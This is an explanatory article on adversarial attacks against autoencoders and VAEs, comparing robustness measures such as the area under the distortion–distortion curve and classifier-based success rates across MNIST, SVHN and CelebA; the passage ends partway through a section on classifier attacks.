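# Measuring how vulnerable autoencoders are to adversarial attack, and whether the metrics match human judgement

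## Autoencoders, attacks on them, and why success is hard to define

An autoencoder is a neural network with two halves, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses an image into a latent code, a list of numbers usually much shorter than the list of pixel values, and the decoder turns that code back into an image, the reconstruction. Training adjusts both halves together until reconstructions are close to their inputs. An adversarial attack on an autoencoder is a small, deliberate change to the input image that spoils the reconstruction or makes it show something else. Two groups published the first such attacks in 2016 and 2017. Researchers have since proposed several ways to score how well an autoencoder withstands them, because no sharp line separates successful attacks from failed ones.

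As of 2026, autoencoders are mostly used inside larger systems. In *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) list image compression, denoising, anomaly detection and generative modelling among their uses, and note that their weaknesses have been studied less than those of classifiers, which assign labels to images. In latent diffusion, the technique behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, one network produces a new latent code and an autoencoder's decoder turns it into the picture. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) describes how to retrain that autoencoder to resist attacks. These attacks include the perturbations that tools such as PhotoGuard and Glaze add to pictures to prevent unauthorised editing, so the attacker may well be the picture's owner.

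Many models that handle text and images together rely on an image tokenizer, which encodes an image as a sequence of entries from a fixed codebook. A decoder can then rebuild the image from that sequence. The tokenizer TiTok reconstructs images well from as few as 32 entries. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* that a weakness in the tokenizer carries over to every model that uses it.

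### Variational autoencoders

Most of the work on attacks concerns the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). In a plain autoencoder the latent code of an image is a single point. In a VAE it is a probability distribution. For every number in the code the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which together define a bell curve, or Gaussian. To get a reconstruction, one draws a sample

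z = μ + σ·ε, with ε drawn from a Gaussian of mean 0 and standard deviation 1,

and passes z through the decoder. Two passes of the same image therefore give slightly different reconstructions. Writing the sample this way keeps the randomness in ε, outside the network, so that a training algorithm can still compute how a small change in μ or σ would alter the result. An attacker needs the same kind of computation, carried back one step further to the pixels.

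Training a VAE means maximising

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term, the reconstruction term, is the log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original image x, averaged over samples z from the code's distribution q(z|x). The second term is a penalty that grows as q(z|x) moves away from a fixed distribution p(z), the prior, which is usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension. The penalty keeps the codes of different images in the same region and stops them from shrinking to isolated points.

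KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a Gaussian code and the standard prior, Kingma and Welling's formula comes to

KL = ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²),

summed over the numbers in the code. Take a code of just one number, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. Its divergence from the prior is ½ (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386), or about 0.82. A code identical to the prior scores 0. The measure is not symmetric: from the prior to this same code the divergence is about 2.81. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, avoid the choice of direction by averaging the two, which here gives about 1.81.

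The usual measure for images is simpler. It is the L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. Two four-pixel images with values (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4) differ by 0.3 and 0.4 in the middle two pixels, so their L2 distance is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The distance doesn't depend on where the changed pixels are or what they depict, so a faint haze over a whole picture and a dark blot in one corner can produce the same L2 distance.

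Several relatives of the basic VAE recur in the experiments:

- A convolutional VAE uses layers that slide small filters across the image, where the simplest VAE connects every unit to every pixel.
- A β-VAE multiplies the KL penalty by a constant β; values above 1 hold the codes closer to the prior, usually at some cost in reconstruction quality.
- A hierarchical VAE stacks several levels of latent codes, each level depending on those above it, and NVAE is a deep model of this kind that generates high-quality images.
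- A VAE-GAN adds a second network during training, the discriminator, which learns to tell the decoder's images from real ones and whose output replaces the pixel-by-pixel comparison in the decoder's training.
- The Deep Recurrent Attentive Writer of *DRAW* (2015) builds an image over several steps, with an encoder and decoder that carry information from one step to the next and an attention window that confines each step to one patch.

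### The compression scenario and the two targeted attacks

The motive for attacking an autoencoder is less obvious than for a classifier, but Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) describe one in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*. A sender and a receiver share a VAE so that they can exchange pictures by sending only short latent codes. The attacker cannot tamper with the data in transit but has a copy of the VAE. The attacker puts a slightly altered picture of a kitten on a web page, and the sender likes it, encodes it and sends the code. The receiver's decoder then produces a different image of the attacker's choosing, such as a request to send money to the attacker's bank account. Stored data can be attacked in the same way. If a surveillance system stores its video as latent codes, whoever analyses the footage later may see what an attacker wanted them to see. Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof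 and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, imagine a contract that turns into a different contract when it is transmitted.

The kitten is a targeted attack, one that tries to make the reconstruction show one chosen other image. An untargeted attack tries only to change or spoil the reconstruction. (Kuzina and colleagues call the two "supervised" and "unsupervised".)

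A targeted attack starts from an image pair, an original x and a target t. The network's weights stay fixed, and the attacker searches for a distortion d to add to x. Write enc for the encoder and dec for the decoder. The output attack compares images:

minimise over d: Δ(dec(enc(x + d)), t) + C·‖d‖, subject to L ≤ x + d ≤ U.

The latent attack compares codes and leaves the decoder out:

minimise over d: Δ(enc(x + d), enc(t)) + C·‖d‖, subject to L ≤ x + d ≤ U.

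Δ is whatever measure of difference suits the objects being compared. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues use L2 distance for the output attack and KL divergence for the latent attack. The term ‖d‖ is the input distortion, the size of the change to the original, which they also measure by L2. L and U are the lowest and highest valid pixel values. Without these limits, the search could return an image with pixels darker than black or brighter than white, which ordinary formats such as JPEG and PNG cannot store.

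When a latent attack uses KL divergence, the dimensions that the encoder fixes most precisely dominate the objective. If two codes have the same standard deviation σ in a dimension, that dimension contributes the squared gap between their means divided by 2σ². A gap of 0.3 contributes 0.045 when σ is 1 and 4.5 when σ is 0.1.

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, turned to the latent attack because their attempts on the output had only blurred the reconstruction. They reasoned that the decoder works only from the code, so an input whose code matches the target's must produce the target's reconstruction. Kos and colleagues had more success attacking the output. Their version aims at the autoencoder's own reconstruction of the target instead of the target itself, and they ran it mainly against VAE-GANs, whose reconstructions are sharper, so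 the two findings may not conflict. Their results varied by dataset. On handwritten digits, the output and latent attacks did equally well. On photographed house numbers, with a zero as the target, about 85% of reconstructions from the latent attack were convincing zeros, compared with about 5% from the output attack. On faces, the output attack did slightly better. The output attack is slower because every step of the search runs the decoder. Generating 1,000 adversarial digits took 734 seconds, compared with 236 for the latent attack.

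Because a VAE's reconstruction is partly random, a single attempt can give a misleading result. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues average 128 attempts for each measurement. Kos and colleagues decode the mean of the code instead of sampling, after checking that sampling usually changes the image only slightly.

### What the constant C does

C sets how much the size of the distortion counts against the attacker's other aim, bringing the reconstruction close to the target. The attacker minimises the distance to the target plus C times the size of the distortion. Suppose one distortion has size 2 and leaves the reconstruction at distance 5 from the target, while another has size 4 and reduces the distance to 3. With C at 0.5, the totals are 6 and 5, so the larger distortion is better for the attacker. With C at 2, they are 9 and 11, so the smaller one is better. At C = 1 they tie. When C is zero,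 distortion adds nothing to the total, and the attacker can change the image as much as the pixel bounds allow. When C is very large, the attacker does best by leaving the image almost untouched and accepting an ordinary reconstruction.

The formula provides no basis for choosing one value of C over another. For the latent attack, Kos and colleagues use 1 on handwritten digits and 10 on house numbers. Tabacof and colleagues instead test 100 values between 2⁻²⁰ and 2²⁰ on each image pair. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues similarly test 51 values, then summarize the results as the area under a curve, the AUDDC.

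### Fixed budgets and untargeted attacks

Instead of putting a price on distortion, an attacker can put a cap on it. Kuzina and colleagues search for the distortion that brings the code closest to the target's, by the averaged KL divergence, among all distortions of size at most 1. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues use a cap for untargeted attacks. Their output version is

maximise over d: Δ(dec(enc(x + d)), dec(enc(x))), subject to ‖d‖ ≤ c,

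and their latent version puts enc(x + d) and enc(x) in place of the two reconstructions. The comparison is with the reconstruction of the clean image and not with the clean image, so the autoencoder's everyday errors do not count as damage.

Untargeted attacks need such a limit more than targeted ones do. A targeted attack has a natural stopping point because the distance to the target cannot fall below zero, whereas an untargeted attack tries to increase a distance. When Kos and colleagues tried an untargeted latent attack without a cap, the distance between codes could always grow further, and the search usually failed to find a reasonable adversarial image.

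The change to an image can be measured and capped in more than one way. Bhagwatkar and colleagues, who attack tokenizers, cap the largest change to any single pixel value, typically at 4 or 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Their cap allows only slight changes, though these can cover the whole image, while an L2 cap also allows a strong change to a few pixels.

A fixed distortion budget makes models easy to compare because every attack gets the same limit, but the result holds only for that limit. Tabacof and colleagues considered a budget tight enough to keep the distortion imperceptible, as earlier work on classifiers had done, but rejected it as too restrictive because the reconstructions stayed visibly different from the targets. A researcher who tested only that budget would have concluded that the autoencoder was safe, though the same network might have looked defenceless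 under a looser one.

### Why no label settles the matter

Success is easy to define when attacking a classifier f. In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for the image x′ nearest to x for which f(x′) differs from f(x). In a targeted attack, the attacker looks for the nearest x′ to which f gives one chosen wrong label. Because each attempt clearly succeeds or fails, a researcher can also choose C by starting with one value at which the attack succeeds and one at which it fails, then repeatedly halving the interval between them to find the borderline. The input distortion at the borderline is a natural measure of the classifier's robustness.

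An autoencoder outputs a whole image, which can be wrong to any degree. In one of Kuzina and colleagues' attacks on NVAE, the reconstructed faces took on the target's hairstyle, smile and the direction it was facing, but did not fully match the target's face. Whether that is a success depends on what the attacker wanted. It would be enough to pass off one kind of face as another, but useless for forging a bank request, where every digit has to be right.

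Distortion of the input is also a matter of degree, and researchers set different limits on it. Tabacof and colleagues hold that people should hardly be able to tell the adversarial image from an ordinary one. Kos and colleagues require only that a person still recognise it as a member of its original class. This difference probably partly explains why Kos and colleagues report successful attacks, while Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that none of theirs reproduced the target well without immediately visible distortion.

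Even the looser standard leaves doubtful cases. In one set of 12 house-number attacks aimed at a zero, 11 reconstructions showed a zero. But two of the altered inputs already looked like zeros, and two more looked like either digit, depending on whether the viewer focused on the light or the dark areas. If an input already looks like the target, an autoencoder that reproduces it is working correctly. The size of the alteration alone does not explain the attacks' effect, though. When Kos and colleagues added random noise of the same magnitude to handwritten digits, the reconstructions did not change significantly.

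A classifier's sharp line between a failed and a successful attack is partly an effect of its last layer. Tabacof and colleagues also varied C in attacks on classifiers, and the probability of the wrong label jumped as the distortion grew. On a logit scale, which undoes the final conversion into probabilities, the score rose roughly in proportion to the distortion, much as an autoencoder's reconstruction gradually approaches its target. An autoencoder has no final step that turns this gradual change into a clear success or failure.

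An attacker can judge a single forgery by looking at the two pictures, but comparing thousands of attacks requires a numerical measure. Kos and colleagues get one by training a classifier on the latent codes, which reintroduces labels.

### MNIST, SVHN and CelebA

Much of the early evidence comes from three public image collections. The simplest is MNIST, which LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe in *The MNIST Database*. It contains 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing, each centred in a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels. Census Bureau employees and high-school students wrote the digits.

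*Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, by Netzer, Wang and colleagues, introduced Street View House Numbers (SVHN) as a harder successor to MNIST, because computers had essentially matched people on MNIST. SVHN contains over 600,000 digits from Google Street View photographs, and one of its two formats consists of 32-by-32-pixel colour crops. Fonts, lighting and sharpness vary so much that people read only about 98% of the test digits correctly. Many crops also contain distracting digits at the sides, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Street View House Numbers*.

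MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset* contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, with large variations in pose and background. The images are in colour and measure 178 by 218 pixels, according to UCF's *CelebA*. Kos and colleagues shrank them to 64 by 64. They left their classifier-based attack out of the CelebA experiments because faces have no natural classes comparable to the ten digits.

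Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues chose the three datasets because they expected each to be more challenging for an autoencoder than the one before. The difficulty of attacks did not follow that order, as SVHN was the easiest to attack and CelebA the hardest. Tabacof and colleagues valued MNIST because it allowed fast, tightly controlled experiments, and SVHN because it added noise and variety while still letting them run many attacks.

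Raw distances are hard to compare across datasets because the images differ in size. An MNIST image has 784 pixel values, an SVHN crop has 3,072 and a 64-by-64 colour image from CelebA has 12,288. Changing every value by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives an L2 distance of 2.8 on MNIST, 5.5 on SVHN and 11.1 on CelebA. Kos and colleagues report both the L2 distance and the root-mean-square difference, which adjusts for the number of values. Their latent attack had a much larger L2 input distortion on CelebA (9.78) than on MNIST (2.96), but a smaller root-mean-square difference (0.088 compared with 0.105).

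## The distortion–distortion curve and the area under it

No single value of C was the right one, so Tabacof and colleagues ran their attack with many values and plotted all the results. Each value produces one attack on an image pair, which gives one point on the plot. The horizontal axis shows the input distortion, which is the distance from the altered input to the original, and the vertical axis shows the distance from the reconstruction to the target. The points for one pair form a falling line. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues later named this plot the distortion–distortion curve and used the area under it, the AUDDC, as a score for the autoencoder.

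### Drawing the curve

Tabacof and colleagues picked 25 image pairs at random and spaced their 100 values of C evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that each was about 1.3 times the one before. On MNIST they attacked a fully connected VAE with a code of 20 numbers, and on SVHN a convolutional VAE with a code of 100. For comparison they also attacked plain autoencoders. Tabacof (2017), in *Exploring Adversarial Images in Deep Neural Networks*, sets out the procedure for one pair as an algorithm:

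1. Encode the target and keep the mean and standard deviation of its code.
2. Choose a value of C and run the latent attack to find the distortion d. The search uses L-BFGS-B, a standard optimisation method that can respect the pixel limits.
3. Encode the altered image x + d, draw a sample from its code, decode it and measure the L2 distance from the result to the target.
4. Repeat the sampling and decoding 100 times with the same d, and average the distances.
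5. Record d and the average, then move on to the next value of C.

The penalty in this version is C times the square of the distortion's size, whereas the 2016 article uses C times the size itself. The axes of the plot stay the same, but a given C leads the attacker to a different point on the curve, so values of C from the two formulas are not interchangeable.

The curves fell almost in a straight line, in both datasets and for both kinds of autoencoder, so each step towards the target required a proportional increase in distortion. Tabacof and colleagues had hoped for a sudden drop, where a little more distortion would deliver the target, but each curve fell steadily to a bend, which they call the hinge, and then went flat. At the hinge, the altered image's code essentially equals the target's code, so further distortion doesn't help the attacker.

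Tabacof and colleagues measured resistance by the distortion at the hinge, which was always well below the distortion needed to replace the original with the target. By this measure, VAEs resisted slightly better than plain autoencoders, and the MNIST networks resisted much better than the SVHN ones. Tabacof and colleagues attribute the difference between datasets to the greater complexity of the SVHN model. That may be right, but the images, network type and code length all changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

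Attacks on the classifiers showed the same straight line on the logit scale, but the line is hard to see in the probabilities. Suppose a classifier has two labels, and each unit of distortion adds 2 to the logit of the wrong one. Starting from a logit of −4, the probability of the wrong label rises from 2% to 12%, then to 50%, 88% and 98%. The logit rises by the same amount each time, but the middle two steps account for 76 of the 96 percentage points. An attacker can stop just past the middle and get the wrong label with just over two units of distortion. An autoencoder's straight curve has no comparable stopping point, so no point stands out as the one to report.

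### From the curve to a single number

Raw distances would make the curves of different pairs incomparable, because some originals are much further from their targets than others. Tabacof and colleagues therefore rescaled both axes, and Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues kept the same scales. Write r(x) for the reconstruction of an image x, that is, dec(enc(x)). The horizontal coordinate of an attack is

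u = ‖d‖ / ‖t − x‖,

the input distortion as a fraction of the distance from original to target. At u = 0 the attacker has changed nothing. At u = 1 the attacker has spent as much distortion as it would take to paste the target over the original, which Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues treat as the largest sensible amount. The vertical coordinate is

v = (‖r(x + d) − t‖ − ‖r(t) − t‖) / (‖r(x) − t‖ − ‖r(t) − t‖).

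The value v equals 1 when the distorted input's reconstruction is as far from the target as the original's reconstruction is, and 0 when it is as close as the target's reconstruction is. Suppose the original is at distance 10 from the target, the original's reconstruction at 9 and the target's reconstruction at 2. A distortion of size 3 that brings the reconstruction to distance 5.5 gives u = 3/10 = 0.3 and v = (5.5 − 2)/(9 − 2) = 0.5.

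To fill in the curve, Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues use C = 0 and 50 values from 2⁻²⁰ to 2²⁰, each about 1.8 times the one before. They average over their usual 128 attempts for each value, so a single image pair takes 6,528 attempts. This averaging differs slightly from Tabacof's algorithm, which decodes one distortion 100 times. The average can be a point that no attempt reached. For example, if half the attempts end at (0.1, 0.9) and half at (0.5, 0.1), the plot shows a point at (0.3, 0.5).

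Straight lines then join neighbouring points, and the AUDDC is the area under them. With the points in order from left to right,

AUDDC = Σ (uᵢ₊₁ − uᵢ) · (vᵢ + vᵢ₊₁)/2.

Each term is the width of one strip times its average height. For example, an attack's curve might pass through (0, 1), (0.2, 0.5), (0.4, 0) and (1, 0). The strip from 0 to 0.2 has an average height of 0.75, so its area is 0.15. The strip from 0.2 to 0.4 has an average height of 0.25, so its area is 0.05. The rest of the curve lies on the axis and adds nothing, so the AUDDC is 0.20. A value near 1 would mean the attacker made almost no progress at any level of distortion.

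Tabacof and colleagues found a curve that descends in a straight line and then stays flat at zero. The area under a curve of this shape is half the distortion at the hinge. Here the hinge is at 0.4, so the area is 0.20. For such curves, the area and the hinge distortion rank autoencoders identically. The area becomes useful when the curve bends elsewhere or has no clear hinge.

An autoencoder that copies its input perfectly would score 0.5, which makes that score a useful reference. The attacker's best move against it is to fade the original into the target. A distortion of size u then leaves both the picture and its copy at a distance of 1 − u from the target, and no other distortion of that size gets closer. The curve is therefore the diagonal from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and the area under it is 0.5. This autoencoder is not vulnerable, since it reproduces exactly what it receives. Some of the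 scores that Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues report for DRAW exceed 0.9. Either such a network resists even a gradual fade into the target, or the attacker's search failed to find distortions that would have worked.

### Equal areas for very different attacks

The attack with an AUDDC of 0.20 in the example above is a full forgery, but it reaches the target only at a distortion of 0.4. A partial forgery whose curve passes through (0, 1), (0.1, 0.158) and (1, 0.158) has about the same AUDDC. It covers most of the distance to the target by a distortion of 0.1 but gets no closer after that. The descent contributes 0.1 × 0.579, or about 0.058, to the area, and the flat stretch contributes 0.9 × 0.158, or about 0.142, for a total of about 0.20.

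The AUDDC rates the full and partial forgeries equally, even though someone forging a contract would need the full one. An attacker passing off one kind of face as another would prefer the partial forgery, because the change to the input is harder to notice.

The two areas are equal because a strip of the curve at a distortion of 0.9 counts as much as a strip of the same width at 0.05. Half of the horizontal axis lies beyond 0.5, where the altered image can be nearer to the target than to the original, and few attackers would want such an image. Averaging the curve's height only over distortions up to 0.1 would separate the two attacks, giving 0.875 for the full forgery and 0.579 for the partial one. But that cut-off is itself a threshold that someone has to choose.

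The same position on the horizontal axis can represent different amounts of visible change, because the distortion is divided by the distance between the original and the target. A distortion of size 2 counts as 0.4 when the two are 5 apart and as 0.2 when they are 10 apart. A viewer who sees only the altered image and doesn't know the target would see no difference between these cases. Averaging AUDDC over many pairs therefore combines values measured on different scales.

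### Every autoencoder has its own vertical scale

The vertical axis is scaled by the attacked network's own reconstructions of the target and the original, so its zero and unit differ between networks. Suppose a sharp autoencoder's reconstructions of the target and the original are at distances 1 and 10 from the target, and a blurry autoencoder's are at distances 4 and 8. If an attack on each network produces a reconstruction at distance 5.5 from the target, the sharp network gets v = 4.5/9 = 0.5 and the blurry one gets v = 1.5/4 = 0.375. The blurry network does worse by this measure, although the two attacked reconstructions are equally far from the target.

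The blurry autoencoder cannot get within 4 of the target even when its input is the target itself, so on a raw scale it would seem robust merely because it reconstructs images poorly. Subtracting ‖r(t) − t‖ corrects for this by removing the part of the distance that the attacker does not cause. However, v = 0 then means a near-perfect copy of the target on the sharp autoencoder but a smear that a viewer may not recognise on the blurry one.

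The direction of the bias is hard to predict. For an attack that leaves the reconstruction at a given raw distance, v is lower if the autoencoder reconstructs the target worse, and higher if its reconstruction of the original is closer to the target, as blurry reconstructions often are. If a network turns every input into the same grey blur, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined. A small but nonzero denominator magnifies noise, so an error of 0.5 in the raw distance changes v by 0.06 for the sharp autoencoder but by 0.125 for the blurry one.

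An output attack can even push v below zero, because it searches for any input whose reconstruction is close to the target, and the target itself is not always the best such input. If the search on the blurry network finds a reconstruction at distance 3.6, then v is −0.1 and that part of the curve subtracts from the area. Tabacof and colleagues describe the target's own reconstruction as the best result an attack can be expected to achieve. That suits the latent attack they ran, because it aims at the target's code.

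The problem arises when someone modifies an autoencoder to make it more robust and uses the AUDDC to check. Sun, Chen and Huang (2020), in *Double Backpropagation for Training Autoencoders against Adversarial Attack*, trained VAEs and DRAW models with an extra penalty on how strongly the reconstruction error responds to small changes in the pixels. On MNIST, the penalty raised the VAE's AUDDC from 0.304 to 0.55 against latent attacks and from 0.277 to 0.447 against output attacks. (The column labels in their tables appear to be swapped, so this reading follows their text.) It also raised the reconstruction loss from 0.238 to 0.319, so the curves before and after have different scales. Much of the gain is probably still real, because in the examples that Sun and colleagues show, an altered digit could fool the network trained with the penalty only once it already looked like the target.

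### Gaps in the curve and loose ends

The 51 values of C may not produce evenly spread points. Very small values all tend to lead to the hinge and very large ones all leave the image nearly unchanged, so many points may cluster at the two ends of the curve, with only straight lines between points to fill in the rest.

Sometimes trying more values of C would not help. Imagine an autoencoder that gives the original's reconstruction until the input is halfway to the target, then switches to the target's. Its true curve stays at 1 up to a distortion of 0.5 and then drops to 0, so the area under it is 0.5. An attacker who runs the output attack with a penalty on distortion, and searches perfectly, will never stop partway, because a distortion of 0.3 adds to the penalty without bringing the output any closer to the target. Depending on C, this attacker either leaves the image alone or goes straight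 to 0.5. The plot then has only the points (0, 1) and (0.5, 0). The line between them gives an area of 0.25, half the true value, and makes a sudden switch look gradual. An attacker who instead capped the distortion, and raised the cap step by step, would find the drop. Real searches are imperfect and often land in between, so the error is probably smaller in practice, but wherever the true curve bulges upwards, the straight line underestimates the area.

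The last point on the curve may lie well short of u = 1, because the attacker has no reason to add distortion once a latent attack has matched the target's code. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues define the score as the area under the interpolated points, but their article gives no rule for continuing the curve from the last point to the right-hand edge. It also gives no rule for points beyond u = 1, which the attack formula permits when C is zero. Anyone who wants to reproduce a score has to look for these rules in the code released with the article. Sun and colleagues also leave the details of their calculation to a supplement.

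The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose that the last measured point of the full forgery is (0.4, 0) and that of the partial forgery is (0.1, 0.158). Three ways of finishing the curve are all reasonable:

| How the curve continues after the last point | Full forgery | Partial forgery |
|---|---|---|
| It stops there | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| It runs flat to u = 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| It runs straight to (1, 0) | 0.20 | 0.13 |

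The full forgery scores 0.20 under every rule because its curve has already reached the axis. The partial forgery scores from 0.06 to 0.20 depending only on the rule, so it can appear three times as effective as the full forgery or no better.

There is a logical argument for the third rule. At u = 1 the attacker can always submit the target itself, and the autoencoder then outputs its ordinary reconstruction of the target, for which v is 0. The curve for the best possible attack is therefore no higher than 0 at u = 1 for any autoencoder. It also never rises, since an attacker who may use more distortion is free to use less. If a measured curve is still at 0.158 when u = 1, or rises anywhere, the search missed a solution that exists. The AUDDC is always a score for an autoencoder together with a particular attack, and a weaker attack makes the same autoencoder look more robust.

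### Areas elsewhere

Researchers who test classifiers also choose between a single budget, meaning one maximum size of perturbation, and a whole curve. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, argue that measuring at one size of perturbation misses global properties that a reliable comparison needs. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends the full curve as the main tool for evaluation. This curve shows the fraction of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly as the permitted perturbation grows. It takes less computation than an autoencoder's curve because it requires only the smallest perturbation that changes each image's label. Counting how many of these perturbations exceed each budget gives the whole curve. An autoencoder has no label to change, so Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues need a separate attack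 for every compromise between the two distances.

*Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) proposes measuring the area under a classifier's accuracy curve, which requires choosing the largest perturbation to include. *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (2019) avoids this choice by measuring the area between the classifier's curve and the accuracy of a naive classifier. The area ends where the attacked classifier does no better than the naive one. One network in that paper had an accuracy of 68.4% on clean images, against 10% for the naive classifier, and lost its advantage at a perturbation of about 0.07. Treating the area as a triangle gives ½ × 0.07 × 0.584, or 0.0204, close to the measured 0.0197. Half the hinge distance is calculated in the same way. But unlike the floor of the AUDDC,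 which varies with the autoencoder, the naive classifier's accuracy is the same for every network tested on a dataset.

Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, adapted the AUDDC to an attacker who can tamper with the latent code on its way from encoder to decoder. They plotted image quality against the size of the change to the code. They measured quality with either SSIM, an index of similarity in local brightness, contrast and structure, or LPIPS, a distance computed from the internal features of a trained vision network. Their axes have no natural limits like those of the AUDDC, so they set limit lines by hand, at 0.4 for SSIM and 0.15 for LPIPS, and measured the area between the line and the curve.

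As long as no curve crosses the limit line, moving the line shifts every score by the same amount, so the models keep their order but the ratios between their scores change. On MNIST, the best of three VAEs scored 0.129 by LPIPS and the worst 0.069, a ratio of nearly two. With the line at 0.30 instead, the same curves would give 0.279 and 0.219, a ratio of about 1.3. Lu and Chen used limits of 0.75 and 0.06 in a later experiment, so those scores cannot be compared directly with the earlier ones.

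The choice of vertical axis can also change the ranking. On CelebA, the standard VAE was the most robust of the three by LPIPS, at 0.134, and the least robust by SSIM, at 0.433. The SSIM scores ranged only from 0.433 to 0.438, so the reversal may be noise. A VAE that Lu and Chen trained on attacked codes shows a clearer problem with using the area. By SSIM, it did better than the ordinary VAE against weak attacks and worse against strong ones, so the two curves crossed. They attributed this to training only on weak attacks. Comparing the areas would offset the advantage against weak attacks with the disadvantage against strong ones, and the result would not describe performance against either.

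### What the area does without

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues accepted these complications because an AUDDC can be computed without deciding how close to the target is close enough, or how much distortion is too much. Laboratories with different success thresholds or different standards for a visible change can still compare their scores, provided they finish their curves in the same way.

They also tried the slope of a regression line through the points, but preferred the area because it agreed better with their own impression of the images. Another reason to distrust the slope is that it can change when the area doesn't. For example, the points (0, 1), (0.2, 0.5) and (0.4, 0) lie on a line with a slope of −2.5. Adding the point (1, 0), which only shows that nothing changes after the hinge, moves the fitted slope to −0.89, but the area stays at 0.20. The regression also gives every point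 equal weight, so the clusters of points at very large and very small C can shift the line. Repeated points don't affect the area because they add no width.

The AUDDC applies only to targeted attacks, because both axes refer to the target. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues, who study untargeted attacks, report the L2 distance between the clean and the attacked reconstruction at several fixed distortion limits, over 2,000 images for each type of attack. On a β-VAE trained on CelebA, they capped the change to any pixel value at levels from 0.04 to 0.07. They chose such ranges by trial, looking for distortions large enough to do damage but small enough to escape notice. This restricts the measurement to attacks that someone might attempt, but it requires a judgement about visibility that the AUDDC does not.

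The AUDDC also needs no labels, only the two images of a pair and the network's reconstructions, so it works the same way for celebrity faces as for digits. *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023), a review of attacks on models trained without labels, lists it as a measure of how far an attack can influence an autoencoder's output. It is a stricter test of an attack than matching the target's label, because a reconstruction that shows a clear zero, but in different handwriting from the target's zero, is still far from the target in L2 distance and counts as a partial failure.

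## Success rates read from a classifier

Kos and colleagues use a classifier that predicts digits from latent codes to check whether an attack has turned a reconstructed digit into another digit. A person would probably check this first, but the area under the distortion–distortion curve doesn't show it. An attack on a 7 succeeds if the reconstruction gets any other label or, by a stricter count, only if it gets the label the attacker wanted.

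### The feedback loop and the two rates

Kos and colleagues freeze the weights of a trained autoencoder and train a classifier f to predict an image's label from its latent code. For MNIST, the code has 50 numbers, and the classifier is a network with two hidden layers of 512 units. It labels 98.05% of the validation digits correctly.

The obvious next step would be to encode the attacked image x + d and classify its code. But the receiver in the compression scenario sees only the picture that the decoder makes from that code. Kos and colleagues therefore send the image through the encoder a second time, in what they call a reconstruction feedback loop:

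1. Encode the attacked image and decode the result, which gives the reconstruction r = dec(enc(x + d)).
2. Encode the reconstruction and classify its code, which gives the label ŷ = f(enc(r)).

The loop improved the classifier's accuracy on attacked images by 60% on average. For N attacks on images with true labels y and target labels t, the two success rates are

rate ignoring the target = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷᵢ ≠ yᵢ],

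rate on target = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷᵢ = tᵢ],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Kos and colleagues leave out images that already belong to the target class, so the rate on target can never be the higher of the two. Suppose an attacker wants zeros from five images that show 3, 3, 7, 8 and 9, and the labels after the loop are 0, 0, 7, 5 and 0. Four labels have changed and three of them have become zero, so the rates are 80% and 60%.

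Neither formula includes the distortion d. An attacker who pasted a zero over every original would get a rate on target close to 100%, so the rates mean little unless the size of the distortion is reported with them. The altered house numbers that already looked like zeros count as full successes if the classifier labels their reconstructions 0.

### Three attacks

Kos and colleagues compare the output and latent attacks with a third, the classifier attack. It minimises the classifier's training loss, with the target label in place of the true one, plus the usual penalty on distortion, so any known method for fooling a classifier works without changes. Their output attack uses the VAE's training loss to measure difference, and their latent attack compares codes by L2 distance.

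The table gives the average L2 size of the distortion and the time needed to make 1,000 adversarial images.

| Attack | MNIST, distortion | MNIST, seconds | SVHN, distortion | SVHN, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 3.36 | 277 | 1.77 | 274 |
| Output | 3.68 | 734 | 2.36 | 895 |
| Latent | 2.96 | 236 | 2.80 | 242 |

On MNIST the latent attack was the fastest and made the smallest changes. On SVHN the classifier attack made the smallest changes, but Kos and colleagues found no value of the constant that made it work.

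### Fooling the classifier without fooling the decoder

The classifier attack on MNIST looks almost perfect when the label is read straight from the attacked image's code, without the feedback loop. For nine of the ten target digits, the classifier mislabelled every attacked image, and nearly all of the wrong labels were the attacker's target.

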